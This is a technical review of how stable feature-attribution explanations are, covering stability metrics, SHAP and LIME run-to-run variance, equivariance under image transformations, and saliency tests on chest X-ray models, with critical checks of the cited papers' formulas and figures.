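| Relative representation stability | $\lVert (h(x) - h(x'))/h(x) \rVert_p$ | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| Relative output stability | $\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert_p$ | 0 | 1,414 if $\epsilon_{min} = 0.001$ |

Only the measure based on the hidden layer detects that the model switched from one warning sign to the other. The output measure gives the worst score because the two applicants have the same output. Accounting for the model's output is therefore not enough to answer the objection that motivated these measures.

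The minimum denominator $\epsilon_{min}$ prevents division by zero when the input, hidden layer or output hardly changes. It also sets the size of the score in those cases, so if the output does not change at all, making $\epsilon_{min}$ ten times smaller makes the score ten times larger. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues do not report the value they used.

The floor does not protect the numerator, where the published formula divides each change by the original attribution score. All three scores in the last column would be infinite under that formula, because the first applicant's second attribution score is 0, so they were calculated by dividing by the length of the whole attribution instead. Attribution scores close to zero cause a milder version of the problem. For the attribution (0.50, 0.30, 0.001), the numerator is 2 if the third score rises to 0.003, but only 0.5 if the first score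 falls by half, to 0.25. A trivial change in an irrelevant feature therefore counts four times as much as a large change in the most important one.

The same difficulty affects the denominator of relative input stability. Percentage change is undefined for a binary feature with the value 0, and tables about people contain many such features.

### The bounds between them

Two inequalities link the measures:

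$$\text{RIS} < \lambda_1 L_1 \times \text{RRS}, \qquad \text{RRS} < \lambda_2 L_2 \times \text{ROS}$$

RIS, RRS and ROS are the input, representation and output measures. $L_1$ is the Lipschitz constant of the first layer, which limits how much that layer can magnify a change in the input, and $L_2$ is the equivalent constant for the layer that produces the logits. The first inequality means that an explanation that is stable relative to the hidden layer must also be fairly stable relative to the input, provided the first layer does not magnify changes much.

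The second inequality holds with $\lambda_2 = \lVert h(x) \rVert_p$, as long as the floor has no effect. The first is flawed. The appendix gives $\lambda_1$ as $\lVert h(x) \rVert_p / \lVert x \rVert_p$, but the line before it implies the inverse, and neither version works when changes are divided feature by feature. For example, suppose a single input $x = 1$ produces the hidden values $x$ and $x - 0.99$, which are 1 and 0.01. Any change in $x$ is a hundred times larger as a percentage of the second hidden value than as a percentage of $x$, so RIS is about 100 times RRS, but the inequality allows a factor of only 1.4. The inverse version would be correct if changes were divided by the length of the whole vector.

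Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues found no violations of the upper limit on RIS in their own data. On one dataset, the limit was on average 233% above the measured value.

### The test on three tables

They used German Credit (1,000 bank clients), COMPAS (18,876 defendants) and Adult (48,842 people, with the task of predicting whether each earns more than $50,000 a year). For each table they trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They then drew 100 test points, made 50 altered copies of each and ran seven explainers:

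- the plain gradient
- gradient-times-input
- Integrated Gradients
- SmoothGrad
- LIME
- SHAP
- a control that assigns random scores

No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the representation and output measures, outperforming the others by a reported 12.7% on average.

That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers chart logarithms of the scores and do not say whether the percentage refers to the logarithms or to the scores, which would be very different advantages. The test also suited SmoothGrad, because they set the noise in its copies of the input to 0.05, the same level they used in the test. The random control is a weak comparison too, because it draws its scores from a bell curve centred on zero, and about 8% of them fall within 0.1 of zero, where small denominators inflate the percentage changes.

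Every explainer had a lower median score for relative input stability than for the other two measures, but we can't infer anything about the explainers from this because the three denominators are in different units. For example, doubling all of a network's logits halves relative output stability wherever the floor is not in use, even though every predicted class stays the same. The scores are useful for little beyond comparing explainers on one model with one measure.

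### Comparing only inputs with similar outputs

Instead of dividing by the model's own change, a researcher can discard inputs on which the model's output changed too much. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, call two inputs similar only if they are close together and their logits for the predicted class differ by at most $\delta$. Their score is the average Euclidean distance between the attributions of similar inputs. To find these inputs, they train a separate image generator for each test image, using about 1,500 copies of that image.

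Kiourti and colleagues ran the score on accurate networks and on deliberately undertrained ones, such as two CIFAR-10 networks that classified 83.9% and 56.9% of images correctly. The score ranked the explainers in the same order for both, whereas an older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the accurate network and fourth for the undertrained one. They conclude that their score measures the explainer and not the quality of the model, a distinction other researchers dispute.

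The constant ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Their formula does not normalise the attributions, so an explainer that produces small scores would rank well on any network. They also set $\delta$ to 5, which is a loose limit. If the other logits stay the same, a change of 5 alters the odds of the predicted class about 150-fold. A stricter limit would still not separate the two loan applicants, because their outputs are identical. SmoothGrad came second for robustness in these tests but had the lowest fidelity.

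### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, use a simpler rule, the prediction-invariance filter. For a set of images $\mathcal{D}$ and an alteration $\tau$, such as a rotation, the filter keeps

$$\mathcal{D}_\tau = \{(x, \tau(x)) : \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(\tau(x)),\; x \in \mathcal{D}\}$$

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare attributions only for pairs of inputs where the model's top class stays the same. An attribution explains a particular prediction, so comparing attributions across two different predictions would mix up the explainer's instability with the model's. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues had already included this condition in their formulas. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar add a report of the retention rate, the share of pairs that meet the condition.

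Their benchmark covers about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each. It has four networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, which are convolutional, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. The explainers are Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from gradients. Each image undergoes five alterations:

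- rotation by 15 degrees
- a horizontal shift of 20 pixels
- a 1.5-fold increase in brightness
- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15
- JPEG compression at quality 40

They score each retained pair by SSIM, Spearman correlation and top-100 Jaccard overlap, and average the three scores into a composite. Before averaging, they rescale the Spearman correlation to run from 0 to 1, so unrelated rankings score 0.5 instead of 0. The table gives the ImageNet results, with the Spearman column converted back to the original scale.

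| Explainer | SSIM | Spearman, rescaled | Spearman, original scale | Top-100 overlap | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Reporting the components separately is useful because it shows that Integrated Gradients produces maps with a similar overall structure before and after an alteration, even though the two sets of top-scoring entries hardly overlap. However, the rescaling makes weak rank correlations look stronger. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe a Spearman score of about 0.60 as moderate, and they treat LIME's 0.58 as a sign that it preserves the ranking of features fairly well, but these scores correspond to correlations of about 0.2 on the original scale.

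The top-100 overlap also suits some explainers better than others. Each map has 150,528 entries, one for each pixel in each colour channel. LIME cuts an image into about 100 patches and gives every pixel in a patch the same score. A typical patch has about 500 pixels, so LIME's top 100 entries are usually an arbitrary selection from a single patch. Grad-CAM starts from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that this coarse grid absorbs small disturbances, which would explain much of Grad-CAM's lead.

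### How many images survived the filter

Averaged over all networks and datasets, 0.1% of shifted images, 0.8% of brightened images and 1.0% of compressed images kept their predicted class. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives separate figures for each network, which average as follows.

| Retention rate (%) | Rotation | Shift | Brightness | Noise | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
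| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 20 | under 0.1 |
| ImageNet | 55 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 71 | under 0.1 |
| COCO | 58 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 76 | 3.0 |

The ImageNet row is hard to believe, because these networks were trained on ImageNet photographs and shifting a 224-pixel-wide picture by 20 pixels preserves nearly all of its content. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute the result to the black border the shift leaves and to changes in the overall distribution of pixel values from brightening and compression. A bug in their software seems at least as likely.

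Results from medical images support that suspicion. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) applied JPEG compression to photographs of skin lesions. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 91% to 77%, so at least 68% of the images kept the same, correct class after compression. Their network had been trained on that type of image and their compression settings may have been milder, but these differences would have to be much larger to explain a drop to below 0.1%.

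A retention rate below 0.1% leaves fewer than 40 pairs from 40,000 ImageNet photographs. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar state that the smallest group in the study had 553 pairs, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Their averages weight all five alterations equally, so three of the five numbers behind each ImageNet average come from a handful of images.

Other figures also conflict. The paper reports an average composite of 0.722 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but its lowest average for any single network on that dataset is 0.790. The detailed scores in the supplement average 0.81. The paper also says predictions survive best on ImageNet, with a retention rate of 63.3%, against 28.9% for COCO. But the ImageNet figure averages only rotation and noise, whereas the COCO figure also includes the three alterations that almost no predictions survive. On rotation and noise alone, COCO's rate is 67%.

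The classification heads, the final layers that turn a network's features into class scores, raise a different problem. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar kept the heads for ImageNet's 1,000 classes when testing on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and for COCO they attached new heads with 80 outputs without training them on the data. They argue that this does not affect stability, because the same head processes both versions of an image. That is true of the comparison, but the attributions then explain the output of an arbitrary layer. The retention rates for COCO also mean little, since an untrained head might give most images the same class whatever they show.

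The ImageNet results under rotation and noise are therefore the sounder part of the evidence. According to the supplement, Grad-CAM averages 0.76 under rotation and 0.88 under noise, Integrated Gradients 0.48 and 0.67, GradientSHAP 0.48 and 0.58, and LIME 0.39 and 0.50. The explainers rank in the same order as in the published averages, but the averages themselves differ.

Keeping only image pairs whose top class is unchanged has two limitations, even when many pairs pass. First, a network's confidence can drop from 95% to 40% without changing the top class. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention a limit on such drops as a possible extension. Second, the filter selects different images for different networks. Under rotation, 68% of ImageNet pairs passed for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 36% for ViT-B/16, so the two networks are compared on different sets of images.

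### Natural corruption in medical images

Repetto and colleagues tested ten explainers on skin, retina and chest images with three kinds of damage that occur in practice: compression, reduced contrast and speckle noise from sensors. For these tests, they do not mention excluding images whose predicted class changed, so some of the measured change in the explanations may be due to a changed diagnosis. Reduced contrast is the most informative case because it barely affected accuracy. On the skin images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 91% to 90%, but SmoothGrad's maps before and after the contrast was reduced had an SSIM of 0.62.

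The best explainer depended on the measure. For the same network under JPEG compression, Grad-CAM++ did better on SSIM, with 0.78 against 0.61 for SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad did much better on Euclidean distance, with 9.6 against 25.9. Grad-CAM++ maps have broad bright areas, where small changes in many pixels can add up to a large distance even when the map looks much the same.

Repetto and colleagues argue that two maps should count as similar if their bright areas are merely close together. Their measure averages each map over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, rescales the result to sum to 1, and compares the two as probability distributions. It tolerates a shift of a pixel or two, but not one of 20.

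### Maps that move with the object

If someone rotates a photograph of a dog, a good heatmap should rotate with the dog. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's formulas compare the heatmap of the original image directly with that of the altered image, and they describe no step that realigns the two. They acknowledge that rotation and shifting break the pixel-by-pixel alignment.

The effect is large. Under a 15-degree rotation, a point 80 pixels from the centre moves 21 pixels. A small hot spot that follows the object perfectly would not overlap its old position, so the benchmark would record complete disagreement among the top-scoring pixels. Grad-CAM loses less because its cells are more than 21 pixels wide. This misalignment may partly explain the benchmark's finding that geometric changes destabilise attributions more than changes in brightness or noise (composites of 0.497 and 0.557). The finding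 is also less consistent than claimed. On CIFAR-10, the supplement's scores for Integrated Gradients average 0.44 under rotation and 0.42 under noise.

The remedy is to apply the same transformation to the original map before comparing. An explainer is equivariant if the map of the transformed image equals the transformed map of the original. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned this into a score for a set $G$ of transformations:

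$$\text{Equiv}(E, x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \cos\big(E(gx),\; g\,E(x)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two maps are proportional, so the scale of the scores does not matter. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose transformations that move pixels without changing their values. They added black margins to pictures of clothing so that a shift would not cut anything off, and they limited rotations to multiples of 90 degrees because a 45-degree turn creates artefacts.

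They also chose networks whose design guarantees the same output before and after the transformation, which answers the objection of Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues for one class of cases. If the matrix $P$ rearranges the pixels, such a network satisfies $f(Px) = f(x)$ for every input. Differentiating both sides gives $P^\top \nabla f(Px) = \nabla f(x)$, so $\nabla f(Px) = P\,\nabla f(x)$. The true gradient must move with the pixels, so any score below 1 means the explainer is at fault.

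Integrated Gradients has the same guarantee if the transformation leaves its baseline image unchanged, as it does with an all-black image. GradientSHAP lacks this guarantee because it uses random baselines. In five failures that Crabbé and van der Schaar picked out from the clothing images, the cosine similarity between GradientSHAP's two maps ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, although the predictions were practically identical.

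The guarantee is fragile. Crabbé and van der Schaar followed networks that started with a strong bias towards ignoring rotations but could lose it in training. Rotation barely affected the predictions throughout training, but the gradients lost much of their equivariance. For such networks, a low score could come from the explainer or from a real change in what the network computes. *HiLRP* (2026), which introduces an explainer for vision transformers, reports a similar pattern in a pretrained network. When the image shifted, the new explainer's maps kept a Spearman correlation of about 0.90, against 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map, but the agreement declined as the network's internal values changed more.

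Equivariance complements the measures based on small disturbances. On 1,000 heartbeat recordings, Crabbé and van der Schaar found that explanations that were more sensitive to noise tended to be less equivariant, but the correlation ranged only from -0.23 to -0.62, depending on the explainer. The equivariance score does not apply to ordinary tables, which have no natural equivalent of a shift or rotation. Like max-sensitivity, it gives a perfect score to a uniformly grey map, but a map that always marks the centre of the picture fails when the image shifts, because the mark does not move with it.

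A network may recognise a dog by its head in one photograph and by the background in the mirror image, and a faithful map should show the difference. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore address equivariance by training the network to use matching regions in both versions. To identify the regions it uses, they search for the small set that most affects the output. They avoid Grad-CAM because its maps can agree even when the network relies on different evidence. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this training raised their stability score for a ViT-B/16 network from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered its accuracy by 0.28 percentage points.

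## Rerunning the same explainer on the same model

LIME and SHAP usually rely on random sampling, so their attributions can change between runs on the same input and model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom a model rated a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. One run of SHAP gave credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the three main reasons, while another gave savings, checking account and credit history. An applicant who received only one of these lists could not tell that another run had given different reasons.

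### Random copies in LIME

Each run of LIME makes new altered copies of the input, so it fits a slightly different linear model. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* that a feature's coefficient can change in size or even in sign.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset, with 1,000 perturbed copies of the case per run. Each run returned five features, but only three appeared consistently. Agreement was much worse for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 time points, which gave LIME 600 features to rank. For two patients, the top feature matched in only 37% and 31% of pairs of runs.

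On images, extra copies may barely help. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found that the top-20 overlap between runs was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies, and they traced this to the weights LIME gives its copies. They calculated that, for an image cut into 20 patches, the default setting gives a weight of about $10^{-7}$ to a copy missing one patch and about $10^{-70}$ to a copy missing ten, which is roughly how many a typical random copy is missing. LIME also penalises large coefficients, and with weights this small the penalty dominates the fit and pushes every score towards zero, so small random differences decide the ranking.

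### Coalitions and backgrounds in SHAP

One of SHAP's two sources of randomness is the choice of coalitions, the subsets of other features to which it adds the feature being scored. An exact calculation needs $2^{d-1}$ coalitions for each of $d$ features, which is 128 per feature for a table with 8 features and 32,768 for one with 16. Kernel SHAP includes every coalition if its budget allows and otherwise draws some at random (*RelShap*, 2026). *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions. Kernel SHAP always includes the 240 coalitions with one or two features present or absent, and draws the other 960 at random from the remaining 32,526.

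The other source is the background sample. Most models cannot make a prediction when a feature is missing, so SHAP fills in absent features with values from other people in the data. With a background sample of $K$ people, the value of a coalition $S$ is

$$v_x(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\; z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big)$$

where $x_S$ contains the applicant's own values for the features in $S$, and $z^{(k)}_{\bar S}$ contains background person $k$'s values for all the others.

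For example, suppose a lender calculates risk as 0.1 for each late payment plus 0.05 for each open loan. An applicant with 3 late payments and 6 open loans scores 0.60. The table shows explanations of this score using two different background samples of two people each.

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Background people (late payments, open loans) | (0, 4) and (2, 2) | (1, 1) and (2, 3) |
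| Value with neither feature | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value with late payments only | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Value with open loans only | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Value with both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **SHAP score for late payments** | **0.20** | **0.15** |
| **SHAP score for open loans** | **0.15** | **0.20** |

With sample A, adding late payments raises the value by 0.20 whether they are added first (from 0.25 to 0.45) or second (from 0.40 to 0.60), so their score is 0.20. Sample B reverses the ranking of the two features. Both calculations are correct and include every coalition. The rankings differ because the applicant's late payments stand out more against the people in sample A, while the open loans stand out more against those in sample B.

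### The dual-seed experiment

Hwang and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen in practice. Their dual-seed protocol uses a model seed, which controls training, and an explainer seed, which selects the background rows. They varied one seed while keeping the other fixed to compare the effect of retraining the model with that of rerunning SHAP. With five seeds of each kind, every test case had ten pairs of explanations for each source of variation.

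They used four tabular datasets about people and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer designed for tabular data. Each run used 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP's official tutorials, and at most 1,024 coalitions.

They compared explanations by Euclidean distance, top-3 Jaccard overlap and rank-biased overlap (RBO). RBO compares two complete rankings but gives more weight to the top places. If $A_\ell$ is the share of features that the first $\ell$ places of both rankings have in common,

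$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{1}{d}$$

Identical rankings score 1. With ten features, swapping the first and second lowers the score to 0.90, but swapping the third and fourth lowers it only to 0.97.

The percentages below are for FT-Transformer with randomly chosen background rows, when only the explainer seed changed.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Usually the larger source of disagreement | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets | Pairs with different top features |
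|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Retraining | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Retraining | 28% | 4.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | Rerunning SHAP | 49% | 42.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | Rerunning SHAP | 24% | Not reported |

For 68% of people in Give Me Some Credit, a dataset on late debt repayment, the top feature was not the same in all five runs. On the two smaller datasets, most of the differences were among lower-ranked features.

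Hwang and colleagues suggest that retraining matters more on small datasets because models trained on little data vary more. Part of the pattern may simply come from overlap between background samples. The diabetes models had only 313 training rows, so any two background samples of 100 shared many of the same people, which by itself reduces the background noise by about a sixth compared with a very large dataset. Four datasets are also too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

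### How much disagreement is large?

A distance of 0.1 between two explanations means little without something to compare it with. Hwang and colleagues therefore calculated how far apart randomly generated explanations would be. For Euclidean distance, they divide a total attribution of $T = 0.4$ among the features at random, using a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. On average, about a third of the features receive 60% to 80% of the total between them. The expected squared distance between two such explanations is

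$$\frac{2T^2}{1+\kappa}\Big(1-\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i^2\Big)$$

where $w_i$ is the average share of feature $i$, and a larger $\kappa$ makes the shares vary less from one explanation to the next.

For rankings, they used a Mallows model, which shuffles a shared order. The probability of a ranking is proportional to $q^m$, where $m$ is the number of pairs of features ordered differently than in the shared order and $q$ is between 0 and 1. They tried several settings of each baseline and took the lowest average distance as the threshold for large disagreement.

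In Hwang and colleagues' main comparison, the share of pairs above the threshold for Euclidean distance rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. For top-3 overlap, the share was between 24% and 49% for FT-Transformer, as the table shows. For RBO, it was between 23% and 42% for three of the five models on Give Me Some Credit. Hwang and colleagues call the reassuring Euclidean result an illusion of stability.

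A small distance can hide a change in ranking, but the two thresholds are not equally strict. With ten features, the formula gives a Euclidean threshold of 0.125, nearly a third of the total attribution. The top-3 threshold is about 0.3. Replacing one of the three features gives a distance of 0.5, so any change in the top-3 set counts as large.

The Mallows baseline changes the top-three set in about 57% of pairs at its mildest setting. Most of the observed rates are well below that, so they do not show that SHAP is as erratic as the random baseline. Hwang and colleagues also chose the baseline settings to roughly match the variation they had observed, so the baselines are of limited use for judging whether that variation is large. The raw frequencies are more informative, because a lender who gives applicants three reasons would have given a different set in a quarter to a half of these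 comparisons.

### Confident predictions

Explanations can vary between runs even when the model's prediction is confident. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions with probabilities above 0.9 or below 0.1 with those between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but feature rankings for confident predictions also changed a lot. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions varied more than those of uncertain ones for several models.

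This may be because many features have small, similar scores, which a little noise can reorder. Only 6.7% of people in that dataset had serious repayment problems, so most of the confident predictions are probably of low risk and may have no dominant reason behind them.

### Steadier reruns with K-Means

Choosing the background more carefully can reduce the noise. One method uses K-Means to group the training rows into 100 clusters and takes a typical point from each as the background. Reruns then agree much more closely. Hwang and colleagues checked the results against explanations that used the entire training set as background.

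On Give Me Some Credit, the average Euclidean distance from the full-data explanation was 0.026 to 0.051 for K-Means, depending on the model, and 0.006 to 0.010 for randomly chosen rows. For the decision tree, the set of top three features differed from the full-data set in 89% of comparisons with K-Means and 6% with random rows. K-Means produced nearly the same explanation on each run, but that explanation usually differed from the full-data one.

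Hwang and colleagues do not call this an error, because a different background defines a different Shapley value. A user who wants to compare an applicant with 100 typical profiles could defend using K-Means. But someone who chose it only to approximate the full-data explanation faster would be misled by the stability of its results. The decision-tree figures are the most reliable, because some of the neural-network comparisons used models whose outputs differed slightly.

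A method from *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) selects background rows that together resemble the full dataset. It stayed much closer to the reference than K-Means did. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs that disagreed about the top feature from 43% to 32%.

### What the experiment could not control

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer seed does not control all of SHAP's randomness. When Kernel SHAP drew coalitions at random, setting its coalition seed had no effect, so they do not attribute all the variation to the background.

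Coalition sampling matters mainly for German Credit, because it has more than ten features and 1,024 coalitions are enough to cover every subset of ten. With all 790 German Credit training rows as background, about 9% to 13% of pairs still had different top-three sets for the two neural networks. For diabetes, which has eight features, disagreement fell to almost zero. The remaining variation on German Credit therefore probably comes from sampling coalitions.

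They also describe the random baselines as practical benchmarks that rest on assumptions, and note that the ten pairs for each person are not independent because the pairs all come from the same five runs.

### Larger samples

The simplest remedy is to fix the random seed, which *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends as one way to make LIME consistent. This takes no extra computation and lets an auditor reproduce an explanation. However, the explanation still depends on an arbitrary seed, and a different one could have given the applicant different reasons.

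Larger samples reduce random error, but slowly. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with different sets of top-three features from 49% to 19%. At 100 rows, explaining the predictions for 9,000 people once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and 1,600 rows require 16 times as many model predictions. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) also found diminishing returns for LIME on text. On film reviews, explanations differed markedly with fewer than about 4,000 samples.

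Zhou and colleagues let LIME decide how many copies it needs. Each time their method, S-LIME, selects a feature, it tests whether the gap between the two leading candidates is larger than the noise. If the gap has a test score of $Z$ and the required score is $Z_\alpha$, the new sample size is

$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z}\right)^2$$

If 1,000 copies give a score of 0.5 and the required score is 1.645, the method needs about 10,800 copies. If two features matter equally, no number of copies is enough, so Zhou and colleagues set a maximum. In the sepsis example they allowed up to 100,000 copies, and every run then agreed on the top feature, although the top-five overlap for one of the two patients was still only 0.78.

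Tan and colleagues' method for images needs far fewer copies because it draws them close to the original, instead of drawing distant ones and giving them tiny weights. With unlimited copies, one version of the method gives the same answer as LIME, but it becomes stable with only 200 to 400.

### Removing the randomness

*DLIME* (2019) replaces LIME's random copies with real training examples. It sorts the training data into clusters, finds the cluster most common among the input's nearest neighbours and fits the linear model to that cluster. The result is the same every time, but the method requires access to the training data. *OptiLIME* (2020) points out that DLIME may also describe the model badly where there are few training examples.

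For SHAP, Kelodjou and colleagues use only complete groups of coalitions. The version that needs the least computation includes the coalitions with exactly one feature present or exactly one absent, which is 30 coalitions for 15 features. Its output is identical on every run if the background stays fixed, and its rankings mostly resemble those from exact SHAP values, but its scores can be far off. For a random forest on credit-card data and a support vector machine on dried-bean data, the scores were on average about as close to the exact values as identical scores for every feature would be.

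### Reporting the uncertainty

Another approach is to keep the randomness and report how large it is. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP that give each score a 95% credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability. Intervals computed from 100 samples contained the more accurate score from 10,000 samples 91% to 97% of the time for LIME and 88% to 98% for SHAP.

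After an initial $S$ samples, they can also estimate how many more a chosen precision $W$ will need:

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar{\pi}\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

Here $s^2$ measures how badly the linear model fits, $\bar{\pi}$ is the average weight of the samples, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 extra samples, depending on the image and the precision. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but in their formula it is the distance from the centre to one end, so an interval with a full width of $W$ needs about four times as many samples in total. A narrow interval does not mean that a linear model suits the classifier. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like LIME, can miss strongly curved behaviour.

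Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how far down a feature ranking a reader can trust it. They run the explainer 50 times, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and find the longest list of top features whose distributions are all clearly separate. Their measure of separation is 0.81 for two bell-shaped distributions of equal spread whose averages are two standard deviations apart, and it approaches 1 as the gap grows. SHAP's scores were almost identical across runs on two of their four datasets. This need not conflict with Hwang and colleagues' findings, because Conti and colleagues do not appear to have redrawn the background sample between runs.

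Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting several runs instead of one. Their report for the loan applicant with the contradictory explanations looks like this:

| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
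| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

No feature reached the top three in at least four runs, so the lender has no good basis for naming three main reasons. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median German Credit applicant, three features met that standard.

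Five runs take five times as long as one. At the speed reported for Give Me Some Credit, that is about 48 seconds per person instead of 10, which is practical for a disputed loan but slow for millions of routine decisions. The extra computation also improves the scores. When SHAP uses every coalition, averaging five runs with 100 background rows each gives exactly the same attribution as one run with all 500 rows.

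## Repeatability and reproducibility in chest X-ray models

Averaging several SHAP runs reduces explainer noise, but it can't remove differences between trained models. If a hospital retrains its pneumonia detector, radiologists used to the old heatmaps would hope for similar ones. Arun and colleagues tested how similar such heatmaps are.

The study used two public sets of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images for detecting pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung, with outlines of the affected area. The other has 14,863 images for detecting pneumonia, with boxes around the affected area. The researchers kept about a tenth of each set for testing.

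They trained two InceptionV3 networks and one DenseNet121, both convolutional architectures, on each dataset. All three performed about equally well, with an AUC (the probability of ranking a diseased X-ray above a healthy one) of 0.889 to 0.909 for pneumothorax and 0.927 to 0.940 for pneumonia.

Five of their eight explainers were gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and XRAI. The other three were:

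- Smooth IG, which averages Integrated Gradients maps over noisy copies of the image
- Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network
- Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map

Arun and colleagues wanted heatmaps to mark the diseased area (localisation) and to change when random numbers replace the network's weights. They also wanted the maps to agree between networks of the same architecture (repeatability) and between architectures (reproducibility).

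### Localisation

To measure localisation, they treated each pixel's score as a prediction that the pixel lies in the diseased area. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie there, and recall is the share of the diseased area that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines the two across every cut-off, with 1 as a perfect score.

They compared the maps with two baselines. The lower one was the average of all outlines or boxes in the training and validation data, so it was the same for every patient. The higher one was a network trained to find the diseased area. For pneumothorax this was a U-Net, which outlines the area, and for pneumonia it was a RetinaNet, which draws boxes around it.

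| AUPRC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth IG (worst explainer) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average picture | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (best explainer) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| U-Net or RetinaNet | 0.404 | 0.596 |

On both datasets, XRAI was the only explainer that did significantly better than the average picture, which ignores both the network and the patient.

Arun and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, and a network may learn to use the tube as a sign of the condition. A faithful map would then highlight the tube, much of which may lie outside the outlined area.

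### The weight-randomisation test

The second criterion comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a heatmap reflects what a network learned, destroying that knowledge should change the heatmap. Their main version of the test, cascading randomisation, works as follows:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the final layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
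3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare the heatmap from each stage with the original.

They also randomised one layer at a time and, in a separate test, trained networks on shuffled labels. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed in these tests, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed when the weights were randomised. In one example, where a network estimated a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, Guided Backprop produced virtually the same map with trained weights as with completely random ones.

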